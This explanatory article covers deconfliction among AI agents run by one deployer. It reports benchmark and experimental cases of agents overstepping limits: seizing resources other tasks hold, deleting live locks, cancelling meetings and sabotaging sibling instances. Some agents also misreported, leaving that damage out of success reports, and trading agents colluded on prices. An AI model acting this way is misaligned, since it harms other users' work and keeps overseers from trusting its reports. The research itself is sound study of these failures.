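# Deconfliction between autonomous AI agents run by one deployer in the same domain

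## What deconfliction is and why AI agents raise it again

Deconfliction means keeping friendly operations from interfering with one another. Armies have long needed it to stop one unit from shelling another. Organisations that run several AI agents in the same domain now need it too. An AI agent is a program built around a language model that uses software tools to work through a task in many steps, with little or no supervision.

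Suppose one company runs two agents on the same computer, and neither knows about the other. The first has just downloaded a large dataset. The second has to install a piece of software, but the installation fails because the disk is full, so it clears the downloads folder. The installation then succeeds, but the first agent has to download the whole dataset again. *ClashBench* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to introduce 268 test cases in which an agent needs something that another task already holds. In 44.5% of runs, the agent completed its own task in a way that harmed the other. The researchers built every case to contain a clash, so this figure doesn't show how often clashes arise in ordinary use.

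No outsider attacked anything here, and the second agent did its job. It also had permission to delete files, but that permission does not show whose files they are. Xie and colleagues make the more general point that the privileges that let an agent inspect or stop another task do not show who owns that task or whether anyone has approved stopping it.

They also define precisely when two tasks conflict. Suppose the incumbent task, the work already under way, occupies an amount *a* of some resource, the new task needs an amount *b*, and the total is *R*. The two conflict when *a* + *b* > *R*, or when running both together makes the new task too slow to meet its requirements. Some resources have no meaningful quantity, such as a network port that only one program can use, and tasks conflict over these when their claims can't both be met. For sharing to count as a conflict, the new task must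 work when the resource is free, fail or slow down while the incumbent holds it, and work again afterwards.

The company in this story is the deployer, the organisation that runs the agents and is responsible for what they do. Each running copy of an agent is an instance, with its own task, memory and view of the world, and two instances of the same model may have no information about each other. The domain is the environment they act in, such as a network, a codebase, a stretch of airspace or a market. Soldiers call harm done by one friendly force to another "blue-on-blue", and the emptied folder is a very small example of it. An old remedy is the carve-out, an area of the domain reserved for one unit or agent and closed to the others.

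### How deconfliction differs from coordination and collusion

Deconfliction is a modest aim. In 2023 Lieutenant General Kevin Kennedy, as head of Air Forces Cyber, the US Air Force's cyber arm, said that military capabilities generally "start with some level of just deconfliction". He said they then move to coordination and synchronisation, and finally to "full-on synergy", and he placed American cyber forces in the middle. His remarks are quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cyber Bosses Seek to Exploit Full Capacity of Joint Force*.

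In a talk that Mark Pomerleau reported for C4ISRNET in December 2016, Colonel Robert "Chipper" Cole distinguished deconfliction from coordination with a hypothetical cyber team trying to locate a telephone. Deconfliction means that no friendly electronic-warfare aircraft disturbs the signals overhead at that moment. Coordination means timing actions so that they help each other, with the team finding the phone just when another aircraft can use the location. Deconfliction here only needs one party to stay away for a while, while coordination needs joint planning.

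Cooperation goes further than deconfliction because the parties work toward a shared goal. Two agents that keep to separate folders and never exchange messages avoid conflict without cooperating. Collusion is cooperation that someone else has good reason not to want. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey of what can go wrong between AI systems, describes it as generally secretive and at a third party's expense.

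The distinction matters in practice because a deployer that lets its trading agents talk so they can stay out of each other's way also makes it easier for them to fix prices. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), by Claude's developer Anthropic, reports experiments in which three to eight agents sold goods in a simulated market, each trying to maximise its own profit. Agents with a private channel agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Even without any channel, they matched each other's prices to the penny through the public listings.

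The survey also names two kinds of failure in which agents should cooperate but don't. Miscoordination happens when agents with the same clear objective cannot fit their actions together. Conflict, in the survey's broad sense, happens when agents with partly different objectives reach an outcome that could have been better for some of them without making the others worse off. *Institutional AI* (2026) argues that the two need different treatment. Common standards and good error handling reduce miscoordination, but conflict results from agents pursuing what scores highest for them and, according to the paper, is likely to persist despite both standards and safety training.

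### Why a shared deployer does not remove the problem

Deconfliction should be easier for a single deployer, which can impose whatever rules it likes without bargaining with a rival. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026) sorts deployments into three tiers and calls the first "singular governance", in which one organisation governs every agent and can act unilaterally across the whole deployment. The department is mainly concerned about agents that meet across organisational boundaries, where no single organisation's controls reach far enough.

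*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* similarly suggests that agents may be most likely to have truly common interests when a single principal runs them on a joint task. If they can also communicate, one agent can announce what it will do and the others can plan around it, since none has a reason to lie.

Under the survey's definition, agents have "common interests" only if their preferences over outcomes are identical. Symmetric preferences don't count, because two agents that each want to win the same prize are rivals. Deployers mostly give agents individual tasks, such as downloading a dataset or installing a package, and each agent succeeds or fails by its own task. The company wants both jobs done, but neither agent has that goal unless somebody has put it in the instructions. Agents that nominally share their deployer's interests can therefore behave like competitors, which is closer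 to the survey's "conflict" than to its "miscoordination".

Anthropic tried a harsher version, inspired by behaviour it had seen in deployment. Three instances of the same model had to rewrite the same program on the same machine, each in a different programming language, and none knew at first that the others existed. With every model tested, the instances soon mistook the others' work for deliberate obstruction and began to sabotage it. Unlike in the full-disk case, no timetable could have satisfied all three orders, because they were incompatible. But much of the hostility came from a wrong guess about why someone kept undoing the work. The instances that stopped fighting had recognised the others as colleagues with contradictory instructions, and several of them asked for a human to step in.

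Cost gives a deployer one lasting reason not to tell every instance everything. According to Anthropic's guide for developers, *Building multi-agent systems*, a team of agents typically uses three to ten times as many tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes, and that customers pay for) as a single agent on an equivalent task. The extra tokens are used to copy context between agents, exchange messages, and write summaries at each handover. Instances also have no common memory unless someone builds it and pays to keep it current.

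Instances that know of each other can still clash if they follow different conventions. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* reports an experiment with two copies of GPT-3.5, one trained on the American practice of pulling over to the right for an ambulance and the other on an Indian rule of pulling over to the left. The trained pair failed to clear the road in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for untrained copies. GPT-3.5 is very old by now, and the survey says such failures will probably fade as models get better at communicating, but the same logic applies to any model, since either rule works if everybody follows it.

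Agents can also conflict because they are too alike. When Anthropic started 30 agents at the same time on a shared programming project, 18 of them gave their branch, a separate line of work within the common code, the same name. Human programmers would be very unlikely to do that, so experience with human teams is a poor guide in this respect. A deployer that runs many copies of one model should expect them to make the same choice at the same time.

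One deployer's agents can also serve different people. If every engineer in a firm runs a personal agent, the firm is responsible for all the agents, but each serves a different engineer. Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026), in *Worse Together*, simulated groups of users who had to share something, such as a budget or a codebase. In all four environments, the group did worse when each user had their own agent than when one agent served everyone. These results come from simulated users doing everyday tasks, and a firm, unlike a group of friends ordering food, can set priorities among its members. Still, the agents in a large firm may have more in common with the agents of such a group than with a team under one commander.

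Security departments already worry about this. In *Cybersecurity Agent Collisions Are Coming And Could Be ‘Very Ugly’* (Alspach, 2026), James Robinson, the security chief of the software company Netskope, described the prospect of six agents on the same side all responding at once to a suspicious email reported by an employee. Harpreet Sidhu of the consultancy Accenture was calmer, pointing out that human analysts already pick up the same case by accident and that the system overseeing their work settles who has priority. Both described what they expect rather than an actual collision between agents.

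### From the "World War II lens" to autonomous cyber agents

Sidhu's confidence is based on human practice, which was already under strain in military cyber operations ten years ago. In the 2016 talk that C4ISRNET reported, Cole, then director of Air Forces Cyber (Forward), said that cyber forces deconflicted through a World War II lens. In that war, each unit had its own area, usually a geographic one, so that friendly forces would not hit each other. Cyber planners were doing much the same, telling units "you're going to carve out your particular area". Cole thought the force would have to move past this model, and saw the obstacle as "really more of an authorities issue" than a technical one, meaning a question of who had the right to decide what.

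In 2026 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a research organisation, applied the phrase to highly autonomous cyber-capable agents (HACCAs). Just Security, quoting the institute's report, describes them as AI systems that could run cyber operations on their own "at the level of sophisticated criminal groups", and possibly of intelligence agencies. HACCAs are a projection, and the report presents them that way.

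IAPS gives deconfliction a single paragraph in its report and calls it critical but often overlooked. It writes that traditional cyber operations handle deconfliction with geographic or domain-based carve-outs, but that this approach "may prove inadequate" for HACCAs. IAPS warns that several instances from one deployer could inadvertently interfere with each other, and that they could also disrupt intelligence collection or espionage that people are running in the same place. The risk could be most acute in swarms and other arrangements where instances make decisions without central coordination. IAPS leaves open whether deployers should respond with technical mechanisms, policy, or both.

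That is the whole passage, and it contains no incident or experiment and doesn't explain why a carve-out that works for people would fail for software. Its one source on the point is Cole's talk, which was about human units and their overlapping authorities. IAPS's extension of the point to AI agents is its own conjecture, though a reasonable one given what happens between coding agents on a shared machine. But those agents work on systems that their deployer owns and can inspect. A deployer whose cyber agent is on someone else's network doesn't own that network and often couldn't inspect it.

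The number of friendly parties may grow in the meantime. Just Security reads a US government memo as leaving room for private firms to run AI-based cyber operations for the government, possibly with long-running agents. Those firms would be separate deployers on the same side, and no single party would have the control over all the agents that makes the single-deployer case look easy.

### Organisation, scale, speed and contact

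The difficulty of deconfliction depends a good deal on how the instances are organised. In a central arrangement, they all answer to one controller. Software developers call it an orchestrator when it is an agent or program that assigns work to other agents. Because the controller tracks what each instance is doing, it can detect that two assignments need the same machine before it hands them out. The weakness is that every instance depends on it. A tiered arrangement puts the instances into groups under intermediate controllers, which pass down orders from above. This copes better with large numbers of instances, but an intermediate controller can detect only the clashes within its own group, so clashes between groups have to be detected at a higher level.

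In a swarm there is no controller at all. The instances decide among themselves, for example by voting, or by passing news from neighbour to neighbour until everyone has it. No single loss can stop a swarm, and for the same reason no one place holds a full list of who is doing what. (Many writers use "swarm" loosely for any large team of agents, including teams with a boss.)

Real systems mix these forms. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* contrasts an orchestrator's subagents, which each do one bounded job and then end, with longer-lived "teammates" that claim many tasks from a shared queue. A coordinator still starts the teammates and collects their results, but it doesn't direct each step. The longer the teammates run, the more information each one accumulates that the others lack.

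Every arrangement gets harder as the number of agents grows. Among *n* instances, *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs could conflict, which is 15 pairs for Robinson's six agents and 990 for a team of 45, the size Anthropic used in a search for software flaws. Most pairs will never touch the same resource, so this is a maximum, but it grows roughly with the square of the number of agents. AI companies now run much larger teams. In 2026, OpenAI set about 10,000 agents, or nearly 50 million pairs, to work on one longstanding mathematical problem. Davenport (2026), in *It's the Agents, Stupid!*, cites that run as a reason to outlaw large swarms. Davenport's estimate that people lose track of what agents are doing at around ten is a judgement, not a measurement, but it would have to be too low by a factor of a thousand for people to keep track of 10,000.

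AI agents can also work much faster than military staffs. Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools, has had teams of agents build a web browser and the database program SQLite from scratch. Lin (2026), in *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, discusses the failures that appear at 1,000 commits per second, a commit being one saved change to the shared code. The campaign against the Islamic State group that Cole described relied on targeting boards, where staffs from different commands compared their plans. Meetings are too slow for agents working at that rate, so whatever keeps the agents apart has to be in place before they start or run as fast as they do.

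Military researchers had imagined something similar for network defence. *Features and Operation of an Autonomous Agent for Cyber Defense* (2019) describes an invented engagement in which three friendly agents guard three devices. A hostile program gets in after a tenth of a second. By the 28th second, one friendly agent is quarantining or destroying another that the enemy has compromised. This is the right decision in the scenario, but it means that one friendly agent attacks another on its own judgement, before an officer would have had time to read the alert.

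The friendly agents in that scenario have a command node above them, but only while the connection holds. *Intelligent Autonomous Agents are Key to Cyber Defense* (2018) says the agent will operate alone in most cases, because communications are impaired or the enemy is watching them. Cole raised the same concern about human forces, asking how friendly units would deconflict once a capable opponent had shut down their channels. Coding agents on a company's own servers rarely face this problem, so their record offers little evidence about it. For agents in a contested network, losing the connection may matter more than how many agents there are or how fast they act, because central coordination depends on communication links. When those links go down, the instances have to decide for themselves as a swarm does, but without the messages a swarm uses to agree.

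## How agents from one deployer damage each other's work

An instance that has lost its controller, or never had one, has to settle conflicts by its own judgement. *ClashBench* directly tests that judgement in conflicts over a resource that another task already holds. Agents can also harm each other when nothing is scarce, by overwriting each other's changes, crowding onto the same task, adjusting the same system in opposite directions, or mistaking each other for attackers.

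### Seizing a resource that another task holds

An agent can seize a resource when a new task needs something that an existing task is using and the agent has enough system privileges to take it. Xie and colleagues' capacity condition, *a* + *b* > *R*, means that the two tasks together need more than is available, and it is easily met. Suppose a graphics card has 80 gigabytes of memory, a program that serves a language model to customers uses 60, and a training job needs 30. They can't both run, because together they need 90. The agent could shrink the training job, wait, or ask somebody. In a run with this kind of conflict, GPT-5.5 shut down the serving program, started the training job, and reported only that training was running.

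The 268 cases, published in September 2026, span 55 types of resource. Most are computing resources such as disk space, database locks and network ports, but 20 cases come from everyday planning. In one, Qwen3.8-Max had to book a room for eight people. It found the only suitable room taken by a team's recurring meeting, cancelled the meeting, and told the user that the booking had gone through.

Xie and colleagues tested 30 combinations of 17 models and three harnesses (Codex, Claude Code and OpenCode). In each run, the incumbent was already working when the agent started, and the agent could run commands without approval. Automatic checks tested whether the new task had succeeded and whether the incumbent was still healthy. A separate language model then read the full record of the run and judged whether the agent had deliberately targeted the incumbent's resource. The researchers checked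 50 of these judgements by hand and agreed with 98%.

Agents completed a seizure, meaning that the new task succeeded and the incumbent failed, in 44.5% of runs overall. Across combinations of model and harness, the rate ranged from 25.2% for Claude Sonnet 5 in Claude Code to 61.2% for Qwen3.8-Max in the same harness. Agents deliberately interfered in 57.1% of runs. This rate is higher because some attempts failed to dislodge the incumbent or didn't get the new task done. Both rates depended heavily on how the incumbent held the resource.

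| How the incumbent holds the resource | Example | Deliberate interference | New task succeeded, incumbent failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared state that anyone can replace | Configuration file | 69.4% | 54.3% |
| Explicit claim (lease or lock) | Database write lock | 52.5% | 54.5% |
| Exclusive name or place | Network port | 84.0% | 48.6% |
| Share of a finite pool | Disk space | 51.0% | 46.5% |
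| Capacity that slows under load | Processor time | 27.3% | 13.9% |

Explicit locks did not visibly protect the incumbents. Agents deliberately interfered somewhat less often when there was a lock, but incumbents with locks failed as often as those whose files anyone could replace. The failure rate for locks is higher than the rate of deliberate interference because an incumbent can also fail without the judge finding any intent. Conflicts over processor time and bandwidth had the best outcomes, probably because both tasks can still run on a slow machine.

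Agents often interfere with each other's work even when they have noticed the conflict, so ignorance explains only part of the damage. Agents explicitly recognised the conflict in 64.7% of runs. They interfered deliberately in 68.5% of those runs, compared with 36.1% of the rest. Some of that gap is to be expected, since an agent can hardly set out to remove something it hasn't noticed. In one run, an agent learned from an error message that another process was holding the lock on a code repository. It wrote "Let me clear the lock file and try again" and deleted the lock, which was still in use.

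Even when the agent reported the conflict to the user, it usually didn't wait for an answer. It interfered before the user could decide in 65.6% of these runs, and stopped to leave the decision to the user in only 19.4%.

Xie and colleagues tested an obvious remedy by adding a sentence that told the agent the machine was shared and asked it to avoid affecting existing work. Completed seizures fell by about six percentage points, to 38.2%, and deliberate interference by about seven, to 49.9%. A sentence permitting the agent to stop local processes raised both rates by similar amounts. Neither sentence changed how often agents recognised a conflict by much more than one point, so the instructions affected the agents' decisions rather than their ability to notice conflicts.

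The effect of the harness was less predictable. When the same model was given the same case in Claude Code and in OpenCode, its decision whether to interfere differed in 17.9% of comparisons, although the average interference rates in the two harnesses were only 1.5 percentage points apart. In one conflict over a communication socket, the agent in Claude Code refused to stop the incumbent without authorisation, while the agent in OpenCode stopped it. A deployer therefore can't assume that a model tested in one harness will treat other agents' work the same way in another.

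Seizure usually comes to light when the other task fails, and the agent responsible may not report it. Xie and colleagues audited the final answers from runs in which an agent had deliberately and successfully seized a resource. In 31.9% of them, the answer reported success and mentioned neither the conflict nor what the agent had done about it. They call this "deceptive concealment", which may be too strong, since a short final answer leaves out many things and an omission doesn't establish an intention to deceive. The omission affects the owner of the broken task in the same way whether or not it was intended.

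All the runs took place in sandboxes on single machines. Most combinations of case and setting had only one run, so comparisons between individual models are rough. The incumbents were ordinary programs that couldn't object, offer to wait, or take the resource back, and nobody knows whether a clash between two agents would end better or worse. The rates shouldn't be applied to autonomous cyber agents. But such an agent, if it has a task to finish and the power to remove what blocks it, will probably often use that power too, because this tendency doesn't depend on the work being programming.

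### Overwriting another agent's change

One agent can destroy another's work even when no resource is scarce. If two agents read the same version of a file and both change it, the last to save overwrites the other's changes. The agent that saved first has often reported its task as finished by then, so the loss shows up later, as a missing feature or a test that no longer passes.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel*, looked for coordination failures in 1,062 runs of Codex, Claude Code and Kimi Code. In each run, a main agent could start sub-agents and give them parts of a programming task. Annotators read every run and found 804 failures across 650 runs. Concurrent writing was the most common of the 13 types of failure, with 213 instances, and in 120 of those an agent overwrote a deliverable. A run could contain several failures, so concurrent writing affected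 at most about one run in five. The sub-agents in each run all worked for one main agent on one task, which should make them easier to coordinate than agents working independently.

The main agent sometimes damages its subagents' work. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026) examined 70 runs in which subagents wrote parts of a larger program. There were 12 cases, across seven of the runs, in which the main agent edited a module that a subagent had written and at least five hidden tests that had been passing then failed. The main agent re-checked nearly every change to shared code, but the breadth of its checks did not reliably indicate whether an edit had broken something.

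Version control catches agents overwriting each other's lines, because it won't merge two changes to the same lines until somebody resolves the difference. It misses changes that break a rule another agent has just introduced elsewhere in the code. *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (Xia, Wu and Park, 2026) gives a small example. A shop's program reads prices from a database. To make it faster, one agent adds a cache that stores recently used prices, and changes the function that updates a price so that it also clears the cached copy. Another agent, which can't see this work, adds a function that updates many prices at once by writing straight to the database. Each change passes its tests, and the two merge without a conflict. A customer then looks up an item at 100, the new function cuts the price to 80, and the next customer still sees 100 because the new function didn't clear the cached copy.

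Xia and colleagues counted only the tests that passed on each change alone but failed on the two together. In 108 runs on constructed tasks, a script altered a function in the web framework Django while an agent wrote code that used it. The combination failed in 105 of these runs (97%). In 834 runs on pairs of real changes from Django's history, the combination failed once.

The gap is unsurprising, because the real changes had already been through human review, which tends to remove these clashes, while the script was designed to cause them. The true rate for agents working in parallel before any review could lie almost anywhere between the two, and Xia and colleagues say that their constructed rates don't estimate it. Claims that agents break each other's code should be checked by running the same tests on the separate changes as on the merged ones. When Xia and colleagues did this, most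 of the clashes from their first round of grading the real changes disappeared, because many were faults that one change already had by itself.

A short message describing the other agent's finished change prevented failure in 89 of the 108 constructed runs. But the researchers generated the message from the script, so it was complete and correct, whereas an agent halfway through its work can only describe what it intends to do.

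Earlier models made poor use of what other agents told them about their work. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave two agents one feature each to add to the same program, with separate workspaces and a channel for messages. Agents based on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on 25% of the tasks, about half the rate of a single agent adding both features. The messages reduced merge conflicts, because the agents told each other which lines they would edit, but made no significant difference to success. In one failed pair, the agents had divided up the lines correctly but never discussed what values the code should use. In a close reading of 50 failed runs, the most common cause, at 42%, was that one agent had clearly said what it was doing and the other carried on as if that work didn't exist. On a subset of 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with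 three and 30.0% with four.

Those models are well behind today's, so the size of the gap has probably changed. Overwriting can also happen without a language model. The AWS outage of October 2025, which the section on locks describes, began when one automated process replaced another's newer work with an older plan.

Overwritten work is also easier to notice and recover in programming than in some other domains. A code repository keeps every earlier version, and its tests give some warning when a change has been lost. An agent that alters the settings of a live network may have no saved version to restore, and no test that shows what another agent's setting was for. The rate at which agents overwrite each other may differ between code and networks, but each case is likely to do more damage on a network.

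### Converging on the same task

If nobody assigns the work, copies of one model can all start on the same task, much as 18 of Anthropic's 30 agents chose the same branch name.

Suppose 16 agents each choose one of 16 equally useful tasks. If they choose at random, the chance that all of them miss a particular task is (15/16)^16, or about 0.356. The expected number of tasks that get at least one agent is then 16 × (1 − 0.356), or about 10.3. Random choice wastes the work of nearly six agents, which is already a good reason to assign tasks. Agents that can't communicate do much worse than this if they reason alike. If all 16 choose the same task, they cover only one. If each has an even chance of choosing the most obvious task and otherwise picks at random from all 16, they cover about seven on average.

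At first, duplicated effort only wastes money. It does damage when the agents finish and each tries to put its own version of the same repair in place.

Both effects appeared in a project that the Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini described in February 2026 in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*. Carlini had 16 instances of Claude Opus 4.6 write a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run, with the goal of compiling the Linux operating system kernel. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, the agents produced 100,000 lines of code and met the goal, at a cost of just under $20,000.

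The agents had no orchestrator and no way to message each other. Each worked on its own copy of the code and usually picked what Carlini calls the "next most obvious" problem. To claim a task, an agent added a text file named after the task to a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, the version-control system accepted only the first file, and the second agent had to pick something else. When an agent finished, it merged in the others' changes, uploaded its own, and deleted its claim file. Merge conflicts were frequent, but the agents could generally resolve them.

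Agents working on a compiler in parallel made progress while there were hundreds of separate failing tests, since each agent could take a different one. Once the compiler passed 99% of the tests, each agent took a different small open-source program and tried to get it to compile. But compiling Linux is one giant task, so every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote the others' fixes, which made sixteen agents no more useful than one.

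The claim files couldn't help much at this point, presumably because there was only one visible problem to claim. Carlini broke the problem up using GCC, an established compiler known to work. A new test program compiled most of the Linux files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with the agents' compiler. If the resulting kernel worked, the bug wasn't in the files compiled with the agents' compiler. If it failed, the agent could compile more of the files with GCC to narrow down the source of the bug. The agents could then work in parallel again, on different bugs in different files. Some faults appeared only when two particular files were both compiled with the agents' compiler, and finding those pairs took another technique.

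The remedy combined a random split, which sent the agents to different places, with a trusted reference, which made each piece testable without the rest. Any deployer can easily copy the split. Trusted references are harder to find, because few tasks have a finished rival product to check against. If six security agents all responded to one suspicious email, as Robinson feared, they would need a way to divide a single investigation into independent parts, and there may not be one.

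Carlini is one engineer describing one project, and he doesn't report how often the agents overwrote each other's work. But the arithmetic applies to any kind of work, and better models won't necessarily help. If they all get better at finding the most important problem, they will more often choose the same one.

### Opposing control loops

Agents can also work against each other while doing different jobs and never touching the same file. This can happen when each runs a control loop, repeatedly measuring something and acting to bring it closer to a target. If a heater set to 22 degrees and an air conditioner set to 20 share a room, both will run all day. Each machine's log will show a sensible response to the temperature, so only someone who checks both logs or the electricity bill will see the problem.

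*Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (2026) describes how the same thing could happen in a telecommunications network. When traffic suddenly rises, one controller reroutes it, another adds computing capacity, and a third adjusts the radio, all at once. Each response changes what the other controllers measure, so they can end up correcting each other instead of dealing with the surge.

The most developed vocabulary for such conflicts comes from mobile networks. The radio access network is the part that connects phones to base stations. In its open version, O-RAN, an operator can install control applications from different vendors on a shared controller. Applications that act on timescales between ten milliseconds and a second are called xApps. The operator is one deployer running several automatic decision-makers in one domain, and it may know little about how a vendor's application makes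 decisions. The O-RAN Alliance, which writes the specifications, distinguishes direct, indirect and implicit conflicts.

A direct conflict occurs when two applications set the same parameter. For example, an application that improves coverage might raise a base station's transmission power while one that saves energy lowers it.

In an indirect conflict, the applications set different parameters that affect the same result, and the connection can be observed. *AI-Powered Conflict Management in Open RAN* (Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz, 2026) gives the example of a coverage application that tilts an antenna, which causes more dropped calls. Another application is responsible for keeping dropped calls down but doesn't control the tilt.

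In an implicit conflict, the applications again set different parameters, but the dependency is hidden. In Wadud and colleagues' example, one application detects a crowded cell and steers phones toward neighbouring cells. Another has been cutting power in those neighbouring cells to save energy. The phones move to cells where the signal has just weakened, so users get worse service even though both applications worked as intended.

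The line between indirect and implicit conflicts is blurry, and Wadud and colleagues complain that the official definitions make the difference hard to understand. In *PACIFISTA*, Brach del Prever, D'Oro and colleagues (2024) separate the two by whether the dependency can be observed, so installing a better sensor could change a conflict's class. *Towards xApp Conflict Evaluation with Explainable Machine Learning and Causal Inference* (2025) instead counts a conflict as implicit when one application's parameter alters another's, as when changing a cell's bandwidth changes how much there is to divide among services. For a deployer, the practical point is that implicit conflicts are the hardest to detect (*Experimental evaluation of xApp Conflict Mitigation Framework in O-RAN*, 2025). A simple check for two agents writing to the same place will find only direct conflicts.

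Several groups have measured the damage from these conflicts. Brach del Prever and colleagues ran an application that maximises throughput, the amount of data delivered, beside one that minimises energy use. The allocation of radio capacity swung back and forth between the allocations that suited each goal. Throughput fell to about half of what the first application achieved alone, and the network used more capacity than it did under the energy-saving application alone.

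*Confidence-Aware xApp Conflict Triage in Open RAN* (Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz, 2026) simulates a network with 13 base stations and 117 devices. A coverage application asks for one decibel more power in the same half-second as an energy-saving application asks for one decibel less, so the two requests cancel out. With nobody managing the conflicts, throughput was 68.4 megabits per second. Always letting the coverage application win raised it to 76.8 and also cut energy use by about 2%, which means that granting the energy-saving application's requests had increased energy use. A more selective method, which tolerated some conflicts, delayed others and trimmed the rest, raised throughput to 80.15 megabits per second.

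*Experimental Classification of xApp Conflicts in O-RAN* (Sinha, Dzaferagic and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with real radio equipment and five phones. One application divided the capacity among three groups of users, giving each group about a third. Another guaranteed 40% of the total capacity to one phone in each group. Each guarantee was larger than its group's share, and the three together came to 120% of the capacity. The detector logged 147 direct conflicts, 49 indirect and 11 implicit in 17 minutes.

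Those counts are weak evidence of how common each type is. Each time the guarantees took effect, they caused exactly three direct conflicts and one indirect one, so that ratio comes from the test's design. The 11 implicit conflicts were repeated changes in a group's share, which ordinary swings in traffic could have caused. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge this and note that they counted incompatible requests, not harm to users. The experiment is still a useful warning about layers, because the two applications set different numbers that were incompatible since one was part of the other.

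When agents respond to each other's changes after a delay, a disagreement between them can become an oscillation. *Taming the Agentic RAN* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) describes two agents that have no information about each other. One keeps network delays short for a protected group of users, and the other saves energy. The first agent reserves extra capacity for its users. The second detects idle capacity and reduces the total. Network delays then grow, the first agent reserves more, and the cycle repeats.

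Both agents act on old information. In this set-up the agents acted every five seconds, but an action took about seven seconds to show up in the measurements. An agent that has already done enough can't see the effect yet, so it acts again. If each step has size δ, the agents act every *T* seconds and the delay is τ, the theory predicts swings of at least δ × ⌈τ/*T*⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. With steps of two units of capacity, that comes to 2 × ⌈7/5⌉ = 4 units.

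The measurements support this less firmly than the paper suggests. With both agents running, the total swung by 8.4 units on average after the start-up period, and it didn't move when the delay-protecting agent ran alone. But only the energy-saving agent could change the total, so the total couldn't have moved without it. None of the four set-ups ran the energy-saving agent alone, which would have been the informative comparison. When the researchers raised the load a second time, the total moved by 0, 2, 0, 2 and 6 units in five repetitions, mostly below the predicted minimum.

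The harm to other users can't be clearly attributed to the agents' interaction either, because one badly behaved agent was enough to cause it. A second group of users got too little capacity in under 1% of measurements when no agent changed anything, 55% with the delay-protecting agent alone, and about 40% with both agents.

The applications in these experiments were mostly simple programs following fixed rules, and most of the networks were simulated. None of the tests shows how language models would behave in such a loop. They might detect the pattern and stop, or they might explain away each swing and keep going. The mechanism needs only two targets that can't both be met and something shared that both agents can influence, and delay makes it worse. These conditions are common in network defence, where one agent may close connections to reduce exposure while another reopens them to restore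 a service, with both following their instructions.

### Mistaking a friendly agent for an intruder

In the cases so far, agents did harm as a side effect of other work. An agent that mistakes another of the deployer's agents for an attacker deliberately interferes with it. This starts when the agent notices something it can't explain, such as a file that keeps reverting, an unfamiliar process or a login at an odd hour. It has no record of who was responsible, so it concludes that someone hostile was, and it blocks, undoes or shuts down whatever it has found.

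There is little evidence on security agents attacking friendly ones, and nobody seems to have measured how often it happens. The closest thing to an observation is Anthropic's test in which three instances on one machine mistook each other's work for sabotage and responded with sabotage of their own. Those instances were coding agents with contradictory orders, and no one had asked them to look for intruders. An agent assigned to find intruders would presumably need less evidence to conclude that another agent was hostile.

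Even a very accurate detector would often act against friendly agents, because they far outnumber hostile ones. Suppose a company's systems handle 10,000 automated sessions a day, and ten of them are hostile. A detector that catches 99% of hostile sessions and wrongly flags 1% of friendly ones will flag about ten intruders and about 100 friendly agents. Roughly ten of every eleven sessions it acts against would be friendly. If the company doubles the number of friendly agents, the false alarms double too, while the number of intruders stays the same.

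Human analysts face the same problem, but they can call a colleague before they disconnect anything. An agent that acts within seconds may quarantine another agent before anyone asks about it. The quarantined agent can't see why it was cut off, which might lead it to suspect an attack. The error could spread this way from one pair of agents to many, although no one has reported this happening.

Letting the agents talk to each other may not be enough. Khatua and colleagues found that when one agent reported that it had added some code, its partner, which couldn't see the other's workspace, often planned as if the code wasn't there. They suggest this may be because developers train models to be cautious about claims they can't check, which is sensible when a user might be lying. They didn't test this explanation.

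Agents doing security work have a better reason for this caution, because an intruder can also claim to be a colleague, and a compromised agent really was one until recently. More trusting models would be less likely to treat unfamiliar colleagues as threats, but more likely to let intruders through. A friendly agent therefore needs proof of identity that an intruder can't easily copy. The later discussion of registers of plans covers ways to provide that proof. An agent can also mistake an operation run by people for a threat, and it may have even less evidence to go on, because the people may have good reasons for not announcing themselves.

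## Dividing the domain into separate areas, and why this can fail

Many of these failures happen only when two agents reach the same thing. If each agent stays in its own part of the domain, it can't delete another's files and doesn't need to know that the others exist. Cole had this method in mind when he spoke of a World War II lens. Armies have long relied on separate areas, and many of their rules about them deal with what happens near the boundaries.

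### How armies draw boundaries

US forces follow the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Fire Support* (2019), a manual on coordinating artillery, air strikes and other attacks that help friendly troops. A senior commander gives each land or naval commander an area of operations. Each of them decides, within their own area, which targets have priority, what an attack should achieve and when it should happen. Neighbouring areas share a boundary, but if two areas don't touch, the higher headquarters is responsible for the space between them.

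Commanders then add more lines and zones. Some, called restrictive, protect friendly forces. For example, an airspace coordination area is a block of air in which aircraft should be reasonably safe from their own side's artillery. The manual's sample map shows one that extends from 300 to 4,000 feet and takes effect at a stated time. Others, called permissive, make attacks faster. Beyond a coordinated fire line, ground units may fire at any time without asking the commander who owns the area, but they must still clear the airspace their shells will cross.

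A land commander draws the fire support coordination line some way ahead of the troops. Pilots need that commander's approval to attack anything short of the line, but can attack much more freely beyond it. Ground and naval units that want to fire beyond it must first coordinate with the other commanders affected. The commander who drew the line remains responsible for coordinating operations on both sides, out to the edge of the area, so the line isn't a boundary. Attacks beyond the line should also cause no harm on it or behind it.

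If this line lies beyond the range of the Marines' artillery, it leaves a strip that the guns can't reach and that pilots can't attack without permission. The enemy is safer there than anywhere else nearby. The Marine Corps added its own line to deal with this. Dividing a domain among software agents could leave similar gaps, where every agent assumes that a problem belongs to someone else.

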